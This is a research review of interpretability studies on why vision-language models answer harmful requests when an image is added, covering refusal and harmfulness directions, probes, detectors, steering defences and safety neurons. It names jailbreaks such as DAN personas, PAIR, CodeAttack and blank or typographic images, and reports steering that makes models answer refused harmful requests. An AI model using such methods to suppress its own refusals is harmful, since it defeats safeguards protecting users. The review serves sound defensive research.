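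| Defence | Attack success, HADES (%) | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench (%) | MM-Vet score | ScienceQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 32.1 | 64.0 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 64.1 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 15.3 | 45.2 |

Both methods did much worse here than in their original tests. Wei and colleagues tested them as competitors to their own defence, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. CMRM's loss of general ability is particularly hard to reconcile with the original paper, where its ScienceQA score fell only from 68.03 to 66.14.

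A possible cause is that the original formulas for CMRM are inconsistent. One adds the difference between the text-only and blank-image states, as above, and another subtracts it. Implementing the second as written would push the hidden state further from text. Wei and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

The gap between ShiftDC and ECSO is more informative about the mechanism. ShiftDC moves an image input to its caption's position along the safety direction, yet on HADES the model still answered 72.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 31.6 percent under ECSO. The difference may arise because ECSO has the model judge its own responses, and this should be checked first. If that doesn't explain it, position along this one direction is not enough to determine whether the model refuses. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026)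 similarly criticizes ShiftDC for removing only the displacement along the refusal direction and leaving the underlying drift in place.

The remaining part may matter more for images that an attacker has optimised. For Qwen2.5-VL with ShiftDC, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 10.31 percent on MM-SafetyBench, but 19.73 percent on one set of optimised images.

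### Captions can state what a picture only suggests

The main weakness of Zou and colleagues' comparison is that the model saw the request when it wrote each caption. For example, a picture might show a person in a hood at a laptop, with a request for the steps of "this activity". A caption written for that request could well say that the person is hacking into a computer. The caption would then state the harm explicitly, while the image only suggests it. The difference between 90 and 65 percent would reflect how clearly each input states the harm, as well as whether the input is text or an image.

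Wei and colleagues point out that a picture can convey a bomb or violence, but fraud, privacy violations and economic harm are hard to infer from an image alone. All three are among Zou and colleagues' categories. A low probe score for a picture of two people signing a document may simply mean that nothing in the input indicates fraud.

Writing the caption also gives the model extra computation. It can identify the objects, connect them with the request and put the result into words over many steps. With only the picture, it has to do all of this in a single pass before it writes its first word. An accurate caption could therefore make the harm easier to detect even if it adds no information.

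This confound can't explain everything. Two thirds of the unsafe inputs include a printed phrase, which the model can caption by copying the words. Separate accuracies for the three kinds of image would be very useful, because if the probe were still about 65 percent accurate on printed phrases alone, ambiguous pictures could not be the reason. Having the model write its captions without seeing the request would test the confound more directly.

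The blank-image results don't have this problem, because they compare identical text. They support the claim that an image can move a harmful request towards the safe side, but not that the model fails to distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, since a blank image has no harmful content to recognise.

### Weak probes and strong detectors

Jiang and colleagues report that HiddenDetect achieves an almost perfect AUROC on MM-SafetyBench, the source of Zou and colleagues' unsafe inputs. HiddenDetect should not work well on images if the middle layers barely separate safe image inputs from unsafe ones. The two studies used different versions of LLaVA, 1.5 and 1.6, but both versions build on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The studies differ most obviously in their safe inputs.

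Jiang and colleagues took their safe requests from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions. A detector can tell these from the printed phrases and generated pictures in MM-SafetyBench without detecting any harm. Zou and colleagues removed much of this cue by giving their safe requests the same printed formats as the harmful ones.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how strong such cues can be. Its simple distance-based detector learns only from harmless MM-Vet examples. When it used vectors from FLAVA, a separate image-text model, instead of LLaVA's hidden states, it still reached an AUROC of 0.970 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.982 on FigStep. Nearly perfect separation on these tests therefore isn't evidence that LLaVA recognises the harm.

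The problem becomes visible when the harmless examples are more varied. JailDAM, another detector that learns only from harmless inputs, had an AUROC of 0.913 in a simple test. Its AUROC fell to 0.706 when unfamiliar harmless data, including questions about medical images, was added. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95 to 57 percent.

The same paper then introduced a harder benchmark with safe and unsafe inputs from several sources, both with and without images. The table compares the overall AUROC on the two kinds of test.

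| Detector | Model that supplies the vectors | Safe inputs from MM-Vet only | Mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors built on FLAVA | FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.617 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 | 0.789 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.805 | 0.901 |

The size of that fall is approximate because the FLAVA detector in the first column measures distance from harmless examples, while the one in the second is a trained classifier. The detectors that rely on general image and text features get worse on the mixed benchmark, but HiddenDetect, which uses LLaVA's refusal-related tokens, does not. LLaVA's hidden states evidently carry some information about harm that the general features lack.

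That information may come mostly from text. The mixed benchmark includes text-only prompts, where a model that learned its refusals from text should respond most strongly. An overall score doesn't show how well HiddenDetect works when only the image conveys the harm. In an independent test on FigStep, it barely beat guessing, which is closer to what Zou and colleagues' probe results would suggest.

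Testing on a few familiar benchmarks is also a weakness in research on defences. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) observes that simple attacks succeed easily on these datasets and that simple defences also do surprisingly well. It found that two representative methods of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded often agree only at chance level, which makes evaluations less accurate.

The benign data can make detection scores too high, but Zou and colleagues' 65 percent may be too low. Their safe and unsafe requests still come from different sources, and a third of the inputs contrast LLaVA's own training images with pictures from Stable Diffusion. A probe could use these differences even without any information about harm, so it would probably score noticeably higher than 65 percent if it had enough training data. The small training set may explain why it didn't.

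Running both methods on both datasets with the same model would show how much each factor contributes. If HiddenDetect's score fell sharply on Zou and colleagues' matched inputs, its success on MM-SafetyBench would be due more to the form of the inputs than to their harmfulness. If the score stayed high, the middle layers would contain a refusal signal that the probes missed. The test would need to keep the harm in the same place, text or image, because Wei and colleagues found that probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B separate harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly when the text states the harm.

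## Can a model recognise the harm and still answer?

Zou and colleagues propose that an image makes a harmful request look safe to the model, while Wei and colleagues propose that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Text-only models can also fail in this second way, and experiments on them are easier to interpret because the harm is always in the words.

In most of this work, "recognise" means only that a probe or a direction can distinguish the hidden states of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether this difference affects the model's answer when it is asked if a request is harmful.

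### Two directions at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues recorded hidden states in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the markers that open the model's turn. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the full instruction.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it is hard to tell which of the two properties a hidden state reflects. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For each exception they computed

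$$s^{l} = \cos\!\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{refused, harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{answered, harmless}}\right)$$

where each μ is the average hidden state of a group of ordinary cases. A positive score means that the exception lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last instruction token, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that a model answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored negative. At the last prompt token the signs were reversed, so the hidden states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

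Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of these requests with the harmfulness direction added, and up to 100 percent with the refusal direction. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

For harmless requests, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is weak evidence, because a push towards refusal could favour negative words whatever the question. The change to "Certainly" is much harder to explain that way, which suggests that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request.

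Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal reading, but in some cases the harm reading stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm reading too. Training the models to comply with harmful requests changed their answers but hardly changed the harm reading.

Another of their results shows how common such cases are. They took harmful requests that each model had answered and classified a request as harmful if its average harm reading was positive. This classification was correct for 93.9 percent of the requests in Llama 2, but for only 59.3 percent in Llama 3 and 54.6 percent in Qwen2. By this measure, Llama 2 recognised the harm in almost all the requests it wrongly answered, while the other two models missed it in more than 40 percent of theirs.

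### A harm signal that does not reach the first word

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traces how a harmful request leads to a refusal in Sarvam-30B, a text model for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Multilingual models often refuse a request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training data.

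The researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each language from 100 malicious requests, each paired with a similar benign one. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity between the English direction and those of the five Indian languages was about 0.90. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, although the difference between malicious and benign requests was about one and a half times as large in English.

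The change that accompanies a refusal is almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer. Part of this growth probably comes from the last layer's unusually large hidden states.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of refusal tokens.

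| Layer | Change in log-probability after adding the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The effect disappears before the output. The paper describes it as fading within about two layers, but the table shows a slower decline, with almost all of the effect left at layer 12 and about a third at layer 14.

This looks like the late loss that Jiang and colleagues propose for LLaVA, but the comparison is complicated because this model reasons before it answers. Its first words are part of that reasoning, so a refusal token would be unlikely there even if the model later refused. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 percent of benign ones. A random direction of the same size led to refusals of about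 13 percent of the harmful requests. A harm signal can therefore contribute to a refusal even when the logit lens shows no effect on the first word. Kompella and Mahajan caution that this may not hold for models that answer directly, as LLaVA does.

### A positive danger reading before a harmful answer

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) study language models that skip some layers to save computation. They trained a linear probe at each layer to detect harmful requests from the last input token, and the layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe detected harm but the model still gave a harmful answer.

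The 62 failures make up 31 percent of all the prompts. The share of harmful answers that followed a positive reading would be a better measure of how often recognition fails to produce a refusal. Skipping layers also makes models less safe in general. On one set of jailbreaks, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.33 percent in the full Llama 3 to 41.67 percent in a version that skips layers. Some of the 62 failures may therefore come from the skipped computation.

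Li and Harris also switched one later layer at a time on or off while the model processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a previously skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. Later layers can therefore change the outcome after harm has become readable, but changing a single layer seldom does.

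In a further test, the researchers took the last token's hidden state at layer 16 from a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws. They inserted it into a run for a request for a tutorial on repairing such flaws. The model first wrote that it couldn't provide tutorials, then explained the repairs. The inserted state had added some tendency to refuse without changing the task. This is a single example, though a random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

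### The two directions separate in the late layers

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity peaks around layer 12 and is lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. An input that scores high on harmfulness tends to score high on refusal too when the directions are similar, but it can score high on only one of them when the directions are nearly at right angles.

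Chua and colleagues compared the two readings at layer 27 for successful text jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Jailbreak | Method | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Tells the model to play an unrestricted persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request repeatedly | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Low | Low |

Only the DAN jailbreak matches the idea of a model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse. PAIR is harder to explain because the model answered despite a high refusal reading. A low refusal reading at layer 27 therefore can't explain every successful jailbreak.

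The harm reading rose again while the model was answering DAN and PAIR prompts, and rose less for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. However, they built the direction used for this reading by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so the reading may partly reflect dangerous words in the answer.

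They also trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 43.0 to 9.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and the model refused fewer harmless prompts than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Linking the directions may not account for the whole advantage, because the training also kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. On CodeAttack, the rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 percent, as one would expect if the model had little harm signal to link to refusal.

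### Harmful text with an image added

Chua and colleagues leave vision-language models to future work. Wei and colleagues tested the same idea on three of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

Wei and colleagues object to tests with implicit harm because these tests change the text as well as adding an image. For example, "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" becomes "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", with a picture of hacking. If the model answers, the reason may be the vaguer wording rather than the image. They therefore kept the harmful text and compared the model's hidden states with and without an image. They found that even a blank image raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES by about 28 percentage points.

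The analysis of hidden states used 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 benign requests from LLaVA's training data. These formed three groups: harmful inputs the model refused, harmful inputs it answered, and benign requests.

The researchers compared benign requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At layer 19 of LLaVA, the main direction separated benign requests from harmful ones, including those the model answered. The second direction separated refused harmful requests from answered ones. Linear probes distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, and the two other models gave similar results.

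Wei and colleagues interpret this as a distinct "jailbreak state", in which the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

### What the three groups can show

Separating benign from harmful requests doesn't require the model to understand the image, because the text already states the harm. It may not even require much understanding of the text. Howard and colleagues found that a probe could identify the category of harm after the first block of a text-only model, where the last token has had only one chance to gather information from earlier words. A probe there probably relies mostly on vocabulary.

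The harmful and benign requests in Wei and colleagues' data also differ in topic and style. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) pairs each harmful spoken request with a benign one on the same topic, such as a request to write malware with a request to contain it. It also tests its directions on kinds of harm that were not used to compute them. With similar controls in LLaVA, the probes would be more likely to detect harm rather than topic.

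The separation of refused from answered requests shows that the hidden state already encodes the outcome, but it doesn't explain how the outcome came about. Wei and colleagues sorted the inputs by the model's response, and the hidden state of the last input token determines the first word of that response. In text models, Howard and colleagues could predict refusal almost perfectly from this token. Near the output, its hidden state has to differ between an apology and the start of a set of instructions, but a difference in the middle layers is informative.

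The three groups could differ only in whether the request is harmful and whether the model will answer it, without a special jailbreak state. A fourth group, harmless requests that the model refuses, would help to test this. If these requests lay near the benign requests on harmfulness and near the refused harmful requests on refusal, those two distinctions would be enough to describe all four groups.

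This doesn't weaken the more modest claim that information about harm survives when an image is added, and the evidence for that claim is good when the harm is explicit. Asking LLaVA Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm would show whether the model can still use that information.

### Warnings inside harmful answers

Many harmful answers contain safety warnings, which Wei and colleagues take as further evidence that the model recognises the harm. In their example, LLaVA gives instructions for hacking into devices and ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal.

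The count of warnings comes from a search for set phrases. Some, such as "illegal" and "unethical", usually indicate awareness of a problem, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", are common in any set of instructions. The search would count the hacking answer's advice that "it is essential to cover your tracks to avoid detection" as a safety warning. Running the same search on answers to harmless requests would show how often these phrases appear there.

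Even a genuine warning is weak evidence about the model's hidden state before the answer. The reminder in the hacking example comes at the end, after the model has written six steps about breaking into a device. The model may have recognised the harm only by then, as Chua and colleagues found for some text jailbreaks. A warning at the start of an answer would be better evidence that the model recognised the harm in the prompt.

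### Measuring the shift from refusal to answer

To measure what an image contributes, Wei and colleagues first define a *jailbreak direction*. It runs from the average hidden state of refused harmful requests to that of answered ones, scaled to length 1:

$$d^{l} = \frac{\mu^{l}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{l}_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu^{l}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{l}_{\text{refused}} \rVert}$$

This is a refusal direction in reverse, computed from harmful requests alone. The image-induced shift is the hidden state with the image minus the hidden state for the same text without it. The part of the shift that lies along the jailbreak direction is

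$$s^{l} = \left(h^{l}_{\text{image + text}} - h^{l}_{\text{text}}\right) \cdot d^{l}$$

The requests that the model answers must on average lie further along this direction than the ones it refuses, because that is how Wei and colleagues defined it. But they needn't have a larger shift. In this invented example, the numbers are positions along the jailbreak direction:

| Request | Text alone | With image | Shift |
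|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answered because of the image | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Close to an answer from the text alone | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Both answered requests end at 6, but the image accounts for most of the distance in only one. Wei and colleagues found that the requests LLaVA answered had larger shifts in the middle and deep layers than those it refused. This supports their claim that the image moves requests away from refusal.

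Dividing *s* by the length of the whole shift gives the shift's cosine similarity with the jailbreak direction. This was typically above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for benign ones. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9 percent of the shift's squared length lies along the jailbreak direction, so most of what an image changes can be unrelated to refusal.

### Clearer pictures and larger shifts

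Wei and colleagues added noise to the generated pictures in HADES at four levels, from 25 percent to pure noise. With less noise, the shift grew and the model gave more harmful answers. If unrecognised harm were the main problem, a clearer picture of the harm might be expected to help the model refuse.

They attribute this to the additional harmful content in the clearer pictures, but a clearer picture also shows more of everything else. Adding the same noise to harmless pictures, while keeping the harmful text, would separate the effect of harmful content in the picture from the effect of any recognisable picture.

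Another test used five generated pictures for each request, ranked by their CLIP similarity to the text. With more similar pictures, the shift was larger and the model answered more often. The text stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the difference. But all the requests were harmful, so a picture that matched the request better probably also showed more harm. A relevant picture might also give the model more to describe.

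### Removing the shift

Wei and colleagues built a defence, *JRS-Rem*, that removes the jailbreak-related part of the shift from the last input token:

$$\hat{h}^{l} = h^{l}_{\text{image + text}} - s^{l} d^{l}$$

The method corrects the hidden state only when the shift caused by adding the image has a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the jailbreak direction. The correction returns the hidden state to the position that the text alone had along that direction and leaves its components at right angles to that direction unchanged.

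The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful text with images that combine a generated picture and printed words.

| Change to the hidden state | HADES (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Remove half the jailbreak-related shift | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Remove all of it | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Remove an equal amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

In the reverse experiment, Wei and colleagues took harmful requests that LLaVA had refused and shifted their representations along the jailbreak direction. LLaVA then answered between 67.7 and 80.1 percent of them, depending on the size of the shift. When the shift was in a random direction, it answered at most 1.6 percent. Together, the two experiments are good causal evidence that a request's position along the jailbreak direction helps determine whether LLaVA refuses it.

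The direction doesn't depend much on the type of harm. When Wei and colleagues computed it only from requests about harming animals, it still reduced the success rate of attacks in the violence category from 92.0 to 14.7 percent. The defence barely changed LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, which fell from 32.1 to 31.6.

These results don't show that the model recognised the harm beforehand. Zhang and colleagues made vision-language models refuse harmless image requests by pushing them towards refused texts, so a model can refuse after such a change without recognising any harm. JRS-Rem leaves most harmless requests alone because their shifts are small. To test whether recognition matters, one could push harmless and harmful requests towards refusal in equal steps. If the model refused the harmful ones after a much smaller push, their harmfulness would probably be contributing to the refusal.

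Zou and colleagues' defence, ShiftDC, also removes one component of the image's effect, but along a direction that separates harmful captioned requests from harmless ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench only to 45.7 percent, although its direction came from samples of that benchmark and JRS-Rem's came from HADES. This suggests that the difference between refused and answered harmful requests is a better guide to what controls refusal than the difference between harmful and harmless ones. The two defences also differ in other ways, such as their use of captions, so the direction may not explain the whole gap.

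ECSO also did better than ShiftDC in these tests. Wei and colleagues left out the step in which the model judges its own response, so that step can't explain the difference.

### How much of the disagreement is about the kind of harm?

Wei and colleagues present their hypothesis as an alternative to Zou and colleagues' account, but the two groups tested different things:

| | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
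|---|---|---|
| Location of the harm in the main analysis | Image only | Text, with an image added |
| Input compared with the image version | Request with a caption | Request alone |
| Harmless inputs | Partly matched in format | Ordinary LLaVA requests |
| Total inputs for the analysis | 960 | 10,290 |
| Separation of harmful and harmless image inputs in LLaVA | About 65% accuracy in the middle layers | Near-perfect F1 scores in middle and deep layers |

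For explicit harm, much of the disagreement is about what the directions mean. Both groups find that an image moves the last input token's representation away from the region where the model refuses text. Zou and colleagues call the new position safer, while Wei and colleagues call it a jailbreak state. Zhao and colleagues warn that, in text models, jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests at this token simply because the model answers both. The same would apply to LLaVA if Zou and colleagues' safety direction mainly tracks refusal.

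An answered harmful request can also lie close to the harmless ones and still be distinguishable from them. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for refusal and one for harm. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0), refused harmful ones at (10, 2) and answered harmful ones at (0, 2). A probe trained only on the first two groups would rely mostly on the refusal coordinate and classify the answered harmful requests as safe. A probe trained on all three groups could use the harm coordinate to separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. Reliance on refusal would explain why Zou and colleagues' caption-trained probe classified many harmful image inputs as safe, but not why their image-trained probe did only slightly better.

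That second result leaves a disagreement about implicit harm. LLaVA may not recognise harm that comes only from the image. Wei and colleagues found safety warnings in answers to these prompts too, but their list of phrases makes this weak evidence.

Their defence also worked on implicit harm, though less well in LLaVA. It lowered attack success from 67.0 to 35.3 percent on HADES and from 67.2 to 19.1 percent on MM-SafetyBench. "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" isn't harmful without its image, and a model given only the text may reply that it doesn't know which activity is meant. Returning the hidden state to its text-only position could produce more such replies. Wei and colleagues count every response that isn't judged harmful as a refusal, so we can't tell from their success rates how often this happens.

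Across the three models and two datasets, explicit requests succeeded more often than implicit ones, which hid the harm in the image, in five of six comparisons. In LLaVA, 84.9 percent of explicit HADES requests succeeded, compared with 67.0 percent of implicit ones. The exception was InternVL on HADES, where 31.7 percent of explicit requests and 67.7 percent of implicit ones succeeded. Most of LLaVA's harmful answers to explicit requests can therefore be explained without a failure to recognise harm in images. Implicit requests may have succeeded less often partly because the models sometimes didn't understand the request in the image.

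The distinction between explicit and implicit harm therefore settles only part of the dispute. When the text states the harm, LLaVA's hidden states retain information about it, but the image makes the model less likely to refuse. When only the image conveys the harm, the model may fail to recognise it, fail to refuse despite recognising it, or both.

### Testing recognition and refusal separately

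*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) tested whether the directions that detect harm in vision-language models also control refusal. It studied harm that arises only from the combination of an image and a text, such as a photograph of a fire with a question about where to warm one's hands. In models trained to handle such cases safely, some directions detected the harm with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but removing them either left the refusals intact or made the output incoherent. A direction can therefore detect harm very well without controlling refusal, which is a reason for caution about high probe scores in LLaVA.

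Scoring a model's answers for recognition and refusal separately would give four possible outcomes:

| | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | Refusal for the right reason | Failure to act on recognised harm |
| Doesn't recognise the harm | Refusal for another reason | Failure to recognise the harm |

An ordinary attack success rate combines the two outcomes in the right-hand column. Measuring them separately, using explicit and implicit versions of the same harmful requests, would test the two accounts more directly. Zou and colleagues' account predicts that most harmful answers show no recognition of the harm, while Wei and colleagues' predicts that many do. Scorers would have to consider where in the answer the recognition appears, since a warning in the last sentence may reflect what the model has just written.

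## Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Most measurements inside vision-language models come from LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and other models of that generation. Their developers added a vision encoder to an already trained language model and usually did little safety training with images. Some newer models learned from images and text together from the start, so LLaVA's weaknesses may not carry over to them.

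*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, comparing ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, still combine a vision encoder with an existing language model. The other four are natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B, a version of it that writes out its reasoning before answering, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B.

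### Refusals with and without an image

The researchers presented each of 472 harmful requests in 24 ways, combining eight image conditions with three kinds of text. The image could be missing, blank, random noise, a harmless photograph or a harmful picture, or it could show the request as printed text, handwriting or a poster. The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates in percent for five of the combinations.

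| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, printed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
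| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the text states the harm, adding an image weakens refusal in some models and strengthens it in others. A harmful picture lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7 to 76.9 percent, while a harmless photograph left it almost unchanged at 90.9 percent, so the picture's content mattered. In Qwen3-VL-2B, every kind of image, even a blank one, raised the refusal rate. In most of the other models, the rate changed by only a few percentage points.

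Among the newer models, the largest fall in refusals with a blank image was 7.4 points, in GLM-4.1V. In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, a blank image raised the share of unsafe responses on VLSafe from about 2 to 57 percent. The comparison makes the newer models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as text. An image would be more likely to change the answer to a request that a model barely refuses.

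When only the image conveys the harm, refusal rates vary much more. All ten models refused requests printed in an image more often than harmful pictures. Zou and colleagues found the reverse in LLaVA-1.5, where printed phrases produced more harmful answers than generated pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the newer models read the printed words and respond to them much as they do to text. But the tests also differ, since the images in the ten-model test show the entire request and those in MM-SafetyBench show only a phrase.

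The picture results are harder to interpret, because a photograph may not make clear which harmful activity the user wants help with, and the judge could choose only between refusal and compliance. Even so, the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ widely on pictures. The reasoning version refuses 50.8 percent of the harmful ones and the other version refuses 93.4 percent, though they refuse harmful text almost equally often.

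### The search for safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual *neurons* that contribute to refusals. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an attention step or an MLP computes within a layer, and each model has about a million.

They began with linear probes at the last input token. For text, they compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, and kept the neurons whose values differed most between the two groups. This left about 2,000 candidates per model.

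They tested up to 500 of these neurons by *patching*, or replacing a value while the model runs. They replaced each neuron's value with its average on harmless requests. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if patching it made the model clearly less likely to begin its response with a refusal word, compared with patching 300 control neurons.

When a neuron is missing, others that had little effect before can compensate for it, so a single search would miss some of the relevant neurons. The researchers therefore held all the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs, a form of *ablation*, and repeated the whole search. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons over three rounds.

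The search for image neurons used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images, always with the same neutral instruction. It also covered an additional part of each layer, which gave the method a better chance of finding any.

| | Text neurons | Image neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number per model | 48–130 | 0–9 |
| Change in refusals after ablation, familiar kind of input | −9 to −33 points | −2.8 to −40 points |
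| Same, new dataset | −2 to −21 points | −6.3 to +3.7 points |
| Harmful text, average over all image conditions | −43 points | +0.6 points |
| Neutral text with harmful picture, average | −20 points | +5 points |

The image neurons had large effects only on images like those used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating the single image neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on familiar images and not at all on new ones. Such a neuron probably responds to something specific to the dataset, where more than four fifths of the harmful images came from one collection, BeaverTails-V.

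The text neurons are more informative because ablating them also reduced refusals of harmful pictures, so at least some of these refusals must depend on the same neurons as refusals of text. In the five models where the paper maps them, the text neurons are concentrated in the MLPs of the middle layers.

But the text neurons account for only part of each model's refusals. On average, ablating them lowered the refusal rate from 92 to 49 percent for harmful text and from 65 to 46 percent for harmful pictures. In Qwen3-VL-8B, even the rate for harmful text fell only from 98.3 to 87.2 percent. Either other parts of the model also produce refusals, or the search missed many of the neurons.

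Some of the neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The patching test measured the probability of the first tokens of 17 stock phrases, many of which begin with "I". On a new set of harmful questions, ablating the neurons reduced the share of Qwen3.5-9B's responses containing a stock phrase by 30.5 points, but reduced the share that GPT-4o judged to be refusals by only 7.5. The model mostly kept refusing, but with different wording. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two measures fell by 22.5 and 21.0 points, so that model's neurons evidently affect the decision to refuse.

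A model can refuse harmful images even when the search finds no image neurons in it. The search found none in Gemma-4-31B, yet this model refused 89.1 percent of the harmful pictures with neutral text. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety on images is spread across many neurons, each with too small an effect to pass their test.

### Five directions or fifty

They supported this conclusion by looking at directions instead of single neurons. At one layer, they found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed increasing numbers of them from the hidden states, and counted how many refusals disappeared. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

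| Directions removed | Fall in text refusals | Same, random directions | Fall in image refusals | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect on text levels off after about five directions, while the effect on images keeps growing up to 50. The paper therefore describes text safety as concentrated in those few directions and visual safety as needing at least 50.

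The table supports this only weakly. Removing the text directions barely reduced refusals, and the effect levels off while most refusals remain. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removing one direction at every layer was enough to make text models comply. The five directions here can't be everything that controls refusal on text.

Most of the growth on images also appears in the control, which removes random directions. With the control's effect subtracted, removing one direction lowers image refusals by 25 points and removing fifty lowers them by 28, so by this measure a single direction has nearly the full effect. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the drop grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty, but the paper reports the random control only for Qwen2.5-VL.

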